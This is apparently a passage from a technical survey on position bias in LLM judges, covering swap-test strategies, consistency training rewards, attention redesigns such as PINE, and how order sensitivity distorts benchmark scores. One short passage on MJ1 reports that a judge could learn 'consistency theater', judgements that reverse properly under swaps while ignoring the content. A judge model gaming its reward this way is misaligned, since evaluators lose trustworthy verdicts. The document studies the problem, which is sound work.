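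Llama's judgements of the same RewardBench pair differed between the two orders by an average of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it tended to favour a slot more strongly when the better response was there, and averaging the two judgements recovered that information. This is consistent with the finding by Shaik and colleagues that verdicts on flipped pairs were about as accurate as guessing, because a written verdict shows only which response the judge preferred, not by how much.

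Forcing the average into a definite winner increased the mean squared error, which penalises confident mistakes, from 0.240 to 0.265 for Llama on RewardBench. Keeping the averaged preference as a number gave an error of 0.222 with almost the same accuracy. For a pair like the one in the earlier example, recording "0.50 to 0.40" represents the preference more faithfully than recording a win for *x*.

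### Agree-or-tie on two benchmarks

Soumik (2026), in a paper also titled *Judging the Judges*, compared nine strategies, including an unmodified baseline prompt, on five judges. Some strategies changed the prompt by adding a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning or a reference answer. Others combined several calls to the same model or to models from different companies. The agree-or-tie strategy called the judge once with the answers in each order and recorded a tie unless the verdicts matched. A "combined" strategy added a rubric and step-by-step reasoning to agree-or-tie. The table shows agreement with the benchmarks' labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs and about 200 LLMBar pairs.

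| Judge | MT-Bench: baseline | MT-Bench: agree-or-tie | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: baseline | LLMBar: agree-or-tie | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 53.5% |
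| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 81.0% |

Agree-or-tie slightly raised every judge's score on MT-Bench and lowered it on LLMBar. Much of this difference may come from how Soumik scored ties. The human label was a tie for 24% of the MT-Bench pairs, but four of the five judges declared a tie on only 3% to 4% of them at baseline. A rule that adds ties will sometimes match a human tie. In every LLMBar pair, one response is better, so every tie there counted as an error.

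The loss of accuracy on LLMBar follows from how often the judge's verdict flips when the order is swapped. On a flipped pair with a correct answer, a single call in random order is right half the time, but agree-or-tie returns a tie, which scores nothing. If the judge rarely declares a tie itself, the expected fall in accuracy is half the flip rate. GPT-4o's fall of 11.1 points would correspond to flips on about 22% of pairs.

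If a tie earned half a point, agree-or-tie would have the same expected score as one call in random order. Soumik advises against swapping on benchmarks like LLMBar, but that advice makes sense only where a tie is as bad as choosing the wrong response. Ties are useful to someone who can send unresolved pairs to a human judge.

The combined strategy raised agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both gains remained significant after correction for 20 comparisons. Extra ties can't explain Claude's improvement, because its share of ties fell from 24% to 12%. Changes for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to distinguish from chance. The same strategy lowered Llama's LLMBar score by 13 points, so developers would need to test it on their own judge and task.

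Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible, at no more than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to +1. That figure comes from a test of 50 pairs of identical responses that allowed ties, and judges can usually see that identical texts are equal. The MT-Bench results suggest more order sensitivity. GPT-4o's ties, for example, rose from 14 at baseline to 83 under agree-or-tie. If the first call in each swap resembled the baseline, the extra ties imply that at least 8% to 18% of verdicts changed with the order, depending on the judge.

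Style bias was much larger than position bias in the same study. On pairs of texts with the same content, one with headings and lists and the other in plain prose, the preference for formatting ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges other than GPT-4o. The gap between style bias and position bias is partly an artefact of testing position on identical texts. Swapping the order does little to reduce style bias, because a judge that prefers formatted text will choose it in both orders. Agree-or-tie changed average style bias by no more than 0.06.

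### Separate analyses and a tie option

Zarei and colleagues had each judge write a separate analysis of two summaries before comparing them, to give it more information for the comparison. Each analysis covered one summary's consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency, and could not name a winner. The judge then compared the summaries on each criterion, using the same two analyses in both orders, and could declare a tie.

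In all eight combinations of judge and layout, the share of verdicts that changed with the order was 44% to 65% lower with this procedure than with forced choices on each criterion without the analyses. The table gives that share for three procedures, then two outcomes of the full procedure.

| Judge and layout | Changed: overall forced choice | Changed: forced choice by criterion | Changed: full procedure | Full procedure: same winner twice | Full procedure: tie twice |
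|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 28.0% | 73.8% | 36.0% | 13.4% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, article last | 45.9% | 82.2% | 36.4% | 8.9% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 27.1% | 40.3% | 18.2% | 14.9% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, article last | 48.6% | 49.9% | 27.8% | 13.2% | 59.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 25.2% | 32.8% | 11.4% | 25.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article last | 23.7% | 34.1% | 12.1% | 23.6% | 64.3% |
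| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 53.2% | 40.3% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article last | 32.7% | 37.5% | 13.0% | 29.2% | 57.8% |

The improvement looks larger than it would to most users because the baseline is judging each criterion separately, which had increased disagreement in seven of the eight settings. Compared with an ordinary forced choice between the two summaries, the full procedure reduced disagreement in seven settings but raised it from 28.0% to 36.0% for GPT-4o-mini when the article came first. This comparison is approximate because the forced-choice figure reflects a single overall verdict, while the full procedure's figure pools four criteria.

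Much of the gain came from abstaining by calling a tie. When GPT-OSS-120b saw the article first, the full procedure reduced changed verdicts by 21 percentage points, but it also reduced consistent winners (the same winner in both orders) by 42 points, from 67% to 25%. Ties in both orders replaced all of these verdicts. For every judge except GPT-4o-mini, the procedure removed more consistent winners than changed verdicts.

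However, GPT-OSS-120b abstained selectively, mostly keeping the choices that did not depend on order. With the analyses in place but no tie option, it reversed its preference on 40.9% of pairs when the article came first. With ties allowed, it reversed on about 10% of the pairs for which it picked a winner in both orders. GPT-4o-mini still reversed on 42% to 51% of such pairs, close to the 50% expected from random choices, so its remaining preferences were nearly worthless.

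The evidence is stronger for the tie option than for the written analyses. Adding the tie option to judging by criterion reduced full reversals by more than Zarei and colleagues' allowance for noise in all 16 comparisons, while adding the analyses did so in only six. The study had no human ratings, so its results can't show whether the procedure picks better summaries, or whether people would also have called the tied summaries equal.

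### Mixed evidence on written reasoning

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT was less sensitive to order when it wrote its reasoning before judging. The share of its verdicts that changed with the order fell from 82.5% to 35.0% when it scored both answers, but only from 50.0% to 42.5% when it just named the better one. Both reductions also include the effect of averaging three samples, so they overstate the effect of the reasoning alone.

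Later results vary by judge. In Soumik's trial, step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the LLMBar labels from 74.0% to 87.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement stayed at 83.5%. The analyses that Zarei and colleagues tested made verdicts change less often in all eight settings when ties were allowed, but in only five of eight under forced choice. GPT-OSS-120b became less consistent in both of its forced-choice settings.

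Wang, Zhang and Choi found that judging without written reasoning reduced extreme position bias. They measured how far a judge's preference moved, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the two responses were swapped. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average shift was almost the same with reasoning (0.086) as without it (0.087), but the average squared shift, which gives large shifts more weight, fell from 0.083 with reasoning to 0.037 without it.

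With reasoning, the average shift and the average squared shift are nearly equal. This happens when almost every shift is close to 0 or 1, so GPT-4o probably reversed its verdict completely on 8% to 9% of pairs and barely changed it on the rest. Without reasoning, the same average could come from a shift of about 0.43 on a fifth of the pairs. Once a judge has written an argument for one response, its verdict becomes nearly certain, even if the other order would have led it to argue for the other response. Averaging corrects smaller shifts more easily.

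Skipping the reasoning sometimes reduced accuracy. When the judge named the better response and the researchers averaged its probabilities over both orders, skipping the reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 1.9 points on RewardBench but lowered it by 1.4 points on MT-Bench. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 5.6 points on RewardBench and 3.5 on MT-Bench. A weak judge may need to reason through the responses to find a difference between them, while a strong one can often recognise it directly, and skipping the reasoning keeps its probability more informative.

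The pattern was the opposite for lists. GPT-4o showed less position bias when it first compared every pair of responses in a list than when it ranked the whole list directly. On MT-Bench, the correlation between a response's position and the judgement was 0.033 for the pairwise comparisons and 0.056 for the direct ranking. The direct ranking was still more accurate, at 86.8% compared with 80.8%.

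These experiments used short explanations from models released by mid-2025, so they provide little evidence about the long internal reasoning of newer models. The legal audit by Suttle and Lillis found no consistent benefit from such reasoning.

### Adjusting probabilities and aligning segments

*CalibraEval* (2025) adjusts a judge's probabilities so that its preferences depend less on position. It learns the adjustment from those probabilities, without human labels, and preserves their ranking.

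In the slot-bonus model, the ideal correction for a judge with a fixed bonus of 0.4 subtracts 0.4 from the log-odds of the first slot, so the first response wins only if the judge originally gave it a probability above 60%. But a single adjustment can't help a judge that favours the first slot on some pairs and the second on others. It may also fail with a new prompt, since moving the article reversed the preferred slot for three of the four judges tested by Zarei and colleagues.

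*Split and Merge* (2023) divides both responses into segments, aligns the segments that cover similar content and shows them to the judge together. The judge can then compare two explanations of the same point without reading all of one response first. One segment in each group still has to come first, so the method doesn't remove order from the prompt. It also seems less suitable for a proof or a story, where a passage may make sense only after everything before it.

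### When to pay for a second order

Judging every pair twice roughly doubles the cost, but using a cheaper judge can save more than the second call adds. In Soumik's trial, two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined prompt cost about $0.001 per pair and matched the human label 71.0% of the time. The same procedure with Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $0.015 per pair and matched 69.5% of the time.

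Another way to save money is to run the second order only when a flip is likely. In the slot-bonus model, a judge that favours the first slot can flip only if it initially chooses the first response and the log-odds of that choice are below 2*b*. With a bonus of 0.4 and no randomness, this means the judge's initial probability of choosing the first response is between 50% and 69%.

For a judge that strongly prefers one slot, the written verdict alone can make many second calls unnecessary. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was given the article first and had to choose a summary, it picked the second slot in about 24% of its verdicts, but it picked that slot in both orders on only 1% of pairs. Accepting those second-slot verdicts without a second call would have saved about a quarter of the second calls and missed very few flips. This shortcut would fail for a judge whose flips go both ways.

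The gap between two scores could also help identify which pairs to judge in both orders, since GPT-4's verdicts in the experiment by Wang and colleagues were more stable when its scores were further apart. For open models, the activation probes described in the previous section could help too. These studies show which verdicts are more likely to flip, but none tested a complete procedure that judges only those pairs in both orders.

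Such a procedure should still randomise the first order, or the verdicts on pairs judged only once could systematically favour one model. Judging a random sample of these pairs in both orders would show how many flips the rule misses.

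## Training and redesigning judges to ignore order

Developers who control a model can train it to give the same verdict in both orders, or change its attention so that order cannot affect the result. Prompt-level corrections, such as averaging the results from both orders, leave the model unchanged. Training has made verdicts less likely to change when the order is swapped, but some still do. Changing the attention can prevent this entirely, though the verdicts may be no more accurate than before.

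### Swapped copies in the training data

The simplest approach is to include each training pair twice, once in each order, with the label changed to match. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites examples going back to 2023. Including both orders doubles the training set, so some developers with plenty of data only balance the labels, putting the better response first half the time.

In both cases, a judge that always picks the first slot is right on only half of the training examples, so training doesn't favour that habit. But the model processes the two copies of a pair as unrelated examples, with no penalty for contradicting itself.

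### A reward for being right in both orders

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains judges with reinforcement learning. The judge writes out its reasoning and verdict several times for each prompt, and training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers generated 22,000 pairs of responses, with one known to be worse, such as a wrong answer to a maths problem, so that a program could check every verdict.

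The basic reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The consistency reward is stricter. If *x* is the better response, the judge earns

1 if *J*(*q*; *x*, *y*) = *x* and *J*(*q*; *y*, *x*) = *x*, and 0 otherwise.

A judge that always picks the first slot averages 0.5 under the basic reward and receives no reward under the stricter one. A judge that prefers the worse response in both orders also receives no reward.

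The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on JudgeBench and on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs with known answers.

| Training | PPE: flips | PPE: right in both orders | JudgeBench: flips | JudgeBench: right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 30.2% | 37.4% | 32.3% |
| Each pair in one random order | 36.7% | 38.3% | 32.9% | 36.6% |
| Each pair in both orders | 36.8% | 39.1% | 27.7% | 42.0% |
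| Both orders, with the consistency reward | 28.7% | 43.9% | 26.0% | 45.4% |

Adding swapped copies did not change the flip rate on PPE, although it helped on the much smaller JudgeBench. The consistency reward then cut the PPE flip rate by 8.1 percentage points.

The consistency reward did not make the judge's individual verdicts more accurate. Averaged over the two orders, accuracy on PPE was 58.8% without the reward and 58.3% with it. The share of pairs on which the judge's verdict flipped with the order fell by 8.1 points. Of those, 4.8 points became pairs that the judge got right in both orders and, by subtraction, 3.3 became pairs that it got wrong in both.

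The main benchmark results in the J1 paper come from models trained on both orders without the consistency reward. When the order was swapped, the larger model, with 70 billion parameters, still changed its verdict on 21.9% of PPE pairs and 20.6% of JudgeBench pairs.

### Pooling attempts from both orders

J4R changes how training compares a judge's attempts. In the standard method, called GRPO, the judge makes a group of attempts at one prompt. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The two orders of a pair are separate prompts, so their attempts form separate groups.

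Suppose a judge always picks the response shown first. It is correct in all 16 attempts where the better response comes first and wrong in all 16 where the better response comes second.

| | Better response first | Better response second |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for every attempt | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage when each order has its own group | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage when both orders share a group | +1 | −1 |

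If the two orders are in separate groups, every attempt by a judge that always picks the first slot is exactly average for its group, so training doesn't change the habit. If the orders share a group, the average reward is 0.5. Picking the first slot then earns +1 sixteen times and −1 sixteen times, for no overall gain. The judge can do better only by picking different slots in the two orders, which means basing its choice on the responses.

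J4R adds the shared-group advantage to the separate one because the shared one can be misleading by itself. Xu and colleagues give an example in which a judge does well in one order, with 12 attempts earning 1.5 and four earning 1.0, and badly in the other, with four earning 1.0 and 12 earning nothing. In a shared group, every attempt that earned 1.0 gets the same small advantage of 0.285, even though these attempts were the worst in the first order and the best in the second. A separate group for the second order would give its best attempts an advantage of 1.732.

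Xu and colleagues trained CompassJudger-7B, an existing open judge, on about 10,000 pairs and tested it on JudgeBench. They report how often the judge chose the same response in both orders and how often it was right in both. The last two columns follow from those figures. If the judge sees each pair in one random order, it is right on every pair it gets right in both orders and, on average, on half of the pairs where its verdict changes with the order.

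| Training | Same response in both orders | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Accuracy in one random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 49.1% | 19.7% | 64.7% |
| Balanced labels | 73.4% | 52.0% | 21.4% | 65.3% |
| Swapped copies, same training time | 76.0% | 51.1% | 24.9% | 63.1% |
| Swapped copies, twice the training time | 77.7% | 51.7% | 26.0% | 62.9% |
| Shared group only | 69.4% | 49.1% | 20.3% | 64.4% |
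| J4R (shared and separate groups) | 81.1% | 56.9% | 24.3% | 66.3% |

J4R produced the judge that was most consistent and most often right in both orders. The judge's accuracy in one random order rose by only 1.6 points, or about six pairs out of 350, which is too few to distinguish from chance. On the 1,483 pairs of ReasoningJudgeBench, a benchmark from the same paper, the same measure rose from 53.4% to 54.8%.

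Training on swapped copies did worse. With twice the training time, it raised consistency on JudgeBench by 8.8 points, but 6.3 of those points came from pairs that the judge now got wrong in both orders.

In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) applied both ideas to a judge that compares responses containing images. After each attempt, they swapped the two responses, along with every mention of them in the judge's notes, and had the judge redo its evaluation. They then put the original and swapped attempts in one group. The judge had been choosing Response A about twice as often as Response B, although the correct labels were balanced. With the consistency reward, it chose them almost equally often. This comparison measures only net bias, so individual verdicts could still have flipped when the order changed.

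Unlike J1's consistency reward, MJ1's doesn't require the verdict to be correct. Apart from a small reward for formatting, a verdict that is wrong in both orders earns as much as a correct one that changes to the other response when the order is swapped. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle learn "consistency theater", producing judgements that reverse properly when the responses are swapped but ignore the images.

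### Specialised judges in swap tests

Many judges trained specifically for evaluation still fail swap tests. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several on 620 JudgeBench pairs and reports their "stable accuracy", the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders. The first two judges in the table are general-purpose models.

| Judge | Verdict changed with the order | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders |
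|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31.1% | 46.9% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 28.1% | 53.0% | 19.0% |
| Self-Taught-Eval-70B | 29.5% | 47.7% | 22.7% |
| CompassJudger2-7B | 24.8% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 20.7% | 54.7% | 24.7% |
| JudgePanel, 14B | 17.4% | 68.0% | 14.6% |

Ranking these judges by consistency would be misleading. CompassJudger2-7B changed its verdict less often than the DeepSeek model, but it was also right in both orders less often. Much of its extra consistency came from giving the same wrong verdict in both orders.

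JudgePanel did best on all three measures, though its training didn't reward consistency. Qian and colleagues trained it on written discussions among several evaluators, then rewarded correct verdicts, useful discussion, efficiency and proper formatting. The result fits the quality-gap account, since a judge that can detect the better response has fewer close decisions to make. However, the comparison leaves out Qwen3-14B, the model JudgePanel is built on, so it doesn't show how much of the stability came from this training.

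Some trained judges are far more sensitive to order. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that RRM-7B's accuracy on one set of instruction-following pairs was 75.8% with the responses in one order and 29.6% in the other.

### Making attention symmetrical

Wang and colleagues identified the causal mask and position encodings as the two places where order enters a transformer. They also developed PINE, a method that changes both in an existing model without further training.

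PINE lets each response attend to all of the other, whereas normally only the second can attend to the first. Within a response, each token still attends only to earlier tokens, which preserves word order.

The model also needs positions for the two responses, and the original ones would reveal which came first. PINE therefore assigns positions separately for each token that is gathering information. A token inside a response treats its own response as the last one. Suppose the instructions take up one token and each response two:

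| Token gathering information | Instructions | Response *x* | Response *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| In response *x* | 1 | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| In response *y* | 1 | 2–3 | 4–5 |
| After both, if *x* matters more to it | 1 | 4–5 | 2–3 |

Tokens after the responses, including those of the verdict, belong to neither response. For each of these tokens, PINE calculates how much attention each response would receive without position encodings, divides that by the response's length, and places the higher-scoring response closer to the token. Wang and colleagues found that without the division, the model had a length bias instead of a position bias.

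PINE repeats these steps in every layer and attention head, and no step uses the original order of the responses, so that order provably has no effect. The proof doesn't cover the responses' names, so a judge biased toward the name "Response A" could still change its verdict if that name moved to the other response.

Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench and report the largest gains on the reasoning pairs, where accuracy was mostly 8 to 10 points higher than with a shuffled order. The table gives accuracy on those pairs for six of their judges.

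| Judge | Better response first | Better response second | Average of the two | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
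| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

The shuffled baseline is suspiciously low. If each response is equally likely to come first, accuracy should be about halfway between the two fixed orders, but for four of these judges it is below both. Compared with the average of the fixed orders, PINE changes accuracy by between −6.9 and +6.4 points, and Llama-3-8B gains almost nothing. On all of RewardBench, the changes range from −2.8 to +1.5 points.

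PINE took about twice as long as normal judging on pairs, which is similar to the time needed to judge both orders and combine the results. On a question-answering task with 20 documents, it took about eight times as long. Wang and colleagues had not optimised their code. In their tests with two small judges, PINE was 4.4 and 4.8 points more accurate than judging both orders on the reasoning pairs, but less than one point more accurate on the full benchmark.

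*One Bias After Another* (2026) removed position information from the activations of trained reward models, which reduced position bias in many cases but did not eliminate it.

### Isolating the responses

Another way to make attention symmetrical is to stop the items in a prompt from drawing on one another at all. With a mask that hides the other items, and the same starting position for every item, the score of item *x*ᵢ depends only on the question *q* and the item itself:

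*s*ᵢ = *g*(*q*, *x*ᵢ),

as *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) shows for ranking recommendations.

In *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, Amit (2026) trained three small models to choose from a list of possible actions, with and without this design. The design cut the rate at which reordering changed the choice from 8.3% to 0.1% for Gemma 3 1B, from 18.2% to 1.2% for Qwen3 1.7B, and from 7.2% to 0.7% for Qwen3 4B. Accuracy on the main test set rose by 0.3 to 3.1 points. For Gemma, most of the improvement in stability came from the mask, which lowered the rate to 3.8% on its own, while restarting the positions without a mask raised it to 12.2%.

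Isolation suits batch grading, where the items are unrelated, but it conflicts with the purpose of a comparison. Suppose two proofs match until the fourth step, where one contains an error. A judge that can read both together can find the difference and check that step. Under full isolation, the judge can't read the proofs together, so it can only score each one separately and compare the scores.

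A weaker form of isolation uses a mask to hide the responses from each other but lets the verdict draw on both. When Wang and colleagues tested this, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the reasoning pairs fell to 56.5%, compared with 73.4% for PINE. But they had not retrained the model to work with the mask, and Amit's results suggest that training can recover much of the loss when a task doesn't require direct comparison.

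A judge trained to score single responses can also do well. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a version of J1 that sees one response at a time and earns a reward when the better response in a pair gets the higher score. The 8B version was right on 53.8% of PPE pairs and gave tied scores on 9.4%. Breaking those ties at random would raise its accuracy to 58.5%, close to the 58.3% of the pairwise judge trained with the consistency reward. In this test, scoring responses separately removed the effect of order with no apparent loss of accuracy.

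Masks don't work on every model. *Seeing the Options* (2026) points out that 24 of the 32 layers in Qwen3.5 are recurrent. These layers carry information from one item to the next without ordinary attention, so a mask affects only the other eight.

### Consistency without accuracy

Sorting the responses alphabetically before the judge sees them is an easy way to get perfect consistency. The prompt is then the same whichever order the responses arrive in, so a judge with no randomness will pass every swap test. But a judge that always picks the first slot will still do so, which means it will always pick the response that comes first alphabetically.

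In *DeciForm*, Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) used sorting as a control when testing isolation. Their Qwen-based model changed its choice on 13.4% of multiple-choice questions under at least one of the reorderings they tried. Training and testing it on sorted options cut this to zero but raised accuracy only from 76.5% to 76.7%. Isolation also eliminated the changes, and accuracy reached 77.4%. Tian and colleagues trained each model only once, so even the higher accuracy with isolation may be partly due to chance.

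Consistency is also a poor guide to how often a stable judge is wrong. EvalPlanner-8B, an earlier judge in Whitehouse and colleagues' comparison, flipped on 25.7% of PPE pairs, while J1 with the consistency reward flipped on 28.7%. But EvalPlanner-8B was right in both orders on only 37.3% of pairs, compared with 43.9% for J1.

Studies of consistency training should therefore report how often the judge is right in both orders. This measure excludes verdicts that are wrong in both orders and those that are right in only one. The studies should also report the flip rate, because judges that ignore quality can score very differently on this measure. A judge that picks the alphabetically first response would be right in both orders on about half of pairs, one that picks at random each time on a quarter, and one that always picks the first slot on none. All three would have 50% accuracy if each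 pair were shown once in a random order.

### Who can use these methods

Users of the training methods must be able to update the model's weights, and they need a set of pairs with known answers and substantial computing power. Whitehouse and colleagues trained their 8B judge on eight A100 processors and their 70B judge on 64. PINE needs no training data, but its users must be able to rewrite the attention calculation in every layer. Isolation masks require the same access and usually retraining.

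Users of closed models usually can't do any of this, because they only send text to the provider and get text back, sometimes with probabilities for a few tokens. A provider that offers fine-tuning might let customers train on swapped copies, but it would have to support custom rewards for J1's method and custom grouping for J4R's. Published judges aren't always available either; according to Qian and colleagues, J1's code and trained models are not public. Without access to the weights, users can still score each response in a separate prompt, or judge pairs in both orders and combine the results.

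## What order sensitivity does to benchmark results

A benchmark score adds up hundreds of verdicts. The amount that order sensitivity distorts the score depends on the position of each response in the comparisons and on how the benchmark counts verdicts that change when the order is reversed.

### One model, several scores

Suppose a judge compares model X with a baseline model on 1,000 prompts. On 600 prompts it prefers the same response in both orders, and X wins 330 of these. On the other 400 it picks whichever response comes first. X's score then depends on the benchmark's design.

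| Design | X's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| X always second | 33% | 1.5 points |
| X always first | 73% | 1.4 points |
| One random order per prompt | 53% | 1.6 points |
| Both orders, a flip counts as half a win | 53% | 1.2 points |
| Both orders, flips dropped | 55% | 2.0 points |
| Both orders, X must win both | 33% | 1.5 points |

In the two fixed-order designs, the 95% confidence intervals run from 30% to 36% and from 70% to 76%. Neither comes near 53%, because the standard error measures only how much the score would vary with a different sample of prompts, and every sample would have the same slot arrangement. Using 10,000 prompts would narrow each interval to less than one point either side of its estimate, but the estimate would still be wrong.

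Let *u* be the share of prompts on which the judge always picks the first slot, *c* the share of the remaining prompts that X wins, and *f* the share of the unstable prompts on which X comes first. X's score is

(1 − *u*)*c* + *uf*.

Whoever builds the benchmark chooses *f*, and moving it from 0 to 1 raises X's score by *u*, which is 40 points here. If some flips favour the second slot, they offset the others, and the gap between the two fixed-order scores is twice the judge's net position bias. The median net bias in the audit by Norman and colleagues was 0.045, which would produce a 9-point gap if none of it came from ties.

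Giving every model the same slot can still distort the ranking. Suppose the judge finds model Z easier than X to tell apart from the baseline, so its verdict on Z changes with the order on only 100 of 1,000 prompts, and Z wins 405 of the other 900. With the baseline always first, Z scores 40.5% and ranks above X, which scores 33%. With balanced orders, X leads by 53% to 45.5%. The fixed order lowers X's score by 20 points and Z's by only 5 because X is harder to tell apart from the baseline.

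### What balancing repairs

Balancing sets *f* to one half, which turns the score into

½ + (1 − *u*)(*c* − ½).

The judge's slot preference no longer favors either model, but the unstable prompts still count and pull the score towards 50%. X leads the baseline by ten points (55% to 45%) on the prompts where the judge has a stable preference and by six points (53% to 47%) overall. Six points is the right answer if the responses to the other 400 prompts are equally good, but if the judge missed real differences between them, the balanced score makes the two models look more alike than they are.

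The unstable prompts also carry no information about which model is better. Suppose X is better on 55% of 1,000 prompts. A judge that always picked the better response would score X 5 points above 50%, or 3.2 standard errors. A judge that is unstable on 40% of prompts, and sees each prompt in one random order, would on average score X only 3 points above 50%, or 1.9 standard errors. To get back to 3.2 standard errors, the benchmark would need about 2.8 times as many prompts. The general formula for this multiple is 1/(1 − *u*)², where *u* is the share of unstable prompts.

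Judging every prompt in both orders requires only 1.7 times as many prompts, or 1/(1 − *u*), but each prompt needs two calls. The total is about 3,300 calls, compared with 2,800 for single random orders. So when fewer than half the pairs flip, a developer with plenty of prompts gets more from each call by judging new pairs once. However, the developer can't tell from single verdicts how many pairs flip.

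### Ties, dropped pairs and failures

Counting a flip as half a win gives the same expected score as randomizing the order, so both designs estimate X's win rate over all prompts. Dropping flips estimates X's win rate only on prompts where the judge has a stable preference, which can rank models differently. Suppose model P wins 60% of its stable prompts and flips on 40% of all prompts, while model Q wins 58% of its stable prompts and flips on 10%. P leads if the benchmark drops flips, but Q leads by 57.2% to 56% if a flip counts as half a win.

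*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) analyses a closely related problem, in which a judge may answer that it cannot assess a response. Researchers can exclude such answers, count them as negative or keep them as a third category. Rao and Callison-Burch show that these methods measure different things. Excluding the answers gives a figure that holds for all items only if the excluded items resemble the rest, after allowing for what is known about them.

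Judges flip most often when two responses are close in quality, so flipped pairs rarely meet that condition. A win rate that excludes them covers an easier set of comparisons. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting coverage, the share of items that remain, beside any such figure. X's win rate would then be reported as "55% on the 60% of prompts with a stable verdict".

A survey of 24 recent papers on model judges found that researchers handle ties, refusals and unreadable answers in many different ways and almost never present their method as a deliberate choice.

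### How five benchmarks arrange the order

The main benchmarks all prevent one model from always getting the favored position, but they differ in how they handle verdicts that change when the order is swapped.

| Benchmark | Orders the judge sees | Effect of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, pairwise version | Both | Tie |
| AlpacaEval | One, chosen at random | Unobserved |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Both | One win for each side |
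| JudgeBench | Both | Counts as a wrong answer |
| RewardBench, for judges that compare pairs | One, chosen at random | Unobserved |

MT-Bench's usual headline score avoids position bias because the judge rates one response at a time. Arena-Hard-Auto collects 1,000 verdicts for each model, judging each of 500 prompts in both orders. It gives strong preferences more weight than slight ones, so when the judge's preference flips with the order, the two verdicts cancel out only if they are equally strong.

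JudgeBench has the strictest scoring rule, giving a judge credit for a pair only if it is right in both orders, or right in one and undecided in the other. A judge that must pick a winner and guesses at random scores 25%, compared with 50% if each pair were judged in only one order.

Order sensitivity makes JudgeBench results hard to compare across papers, because a judge's score depends on whether it is based on one judgement per pair or requires the right answer in both orders. Norman and colleagues calculated their agreement figures from a single judgement per pair. GPT-4o-mini matched 67.6% of the labels but flipped its verdict on 38.0% of pairs when the order was swapped. If all the flips were full reversals and the better response came first half the time, it was right in both orders on only about 49% of pairs. Under the same assumptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro drops from 96.4% to 95.4%. The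 change in scoring alone widens the gap between the two judges from 29 points to 47.

### RewardBench's fixed label

RewardBench lists the preferred response first in every pair, so a judge that always answers "A" gets a perfect score if a program keeps that order. When a judge must choose one of the two responses, always putting the better one first raises its accuracy by its net bias towards the first slot, or lowers it by its net bias towards the second. In the tests of PINE, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on the reasoning pairs was almost 18 points higher when the better response always came first than when it always came second.

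Norman and colleagues therefore expected the benchmark to be unusable, and before testing their newest judges, they predicted that no judge would reach a kappa above 0.05 on it. They then randomised the order of each pair, as RewardBench's official script does for judges that write out their verdicts, and used a fixed seed so that others can reproduce the shuffle. All 21 judges did far better than predicted, matching between 82.9% and 95.6% of the labels. The fault therefore came from how a program loaded the pairs rather than from the pairs themselves.

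A developer could at least see from the kappa of zero that something was wrong under the fixed order. Raw accuracy would not have raised suspicion, because it would have been high, as the developer hoped.

### Preference cycles in AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's ranking makes sense only if models' results against its one baseline, GPT-4-Turbo, predict how they would do against one another. That requires the judge's preferences to be transitive, so that if it prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, it also prefers *x* to *z*.

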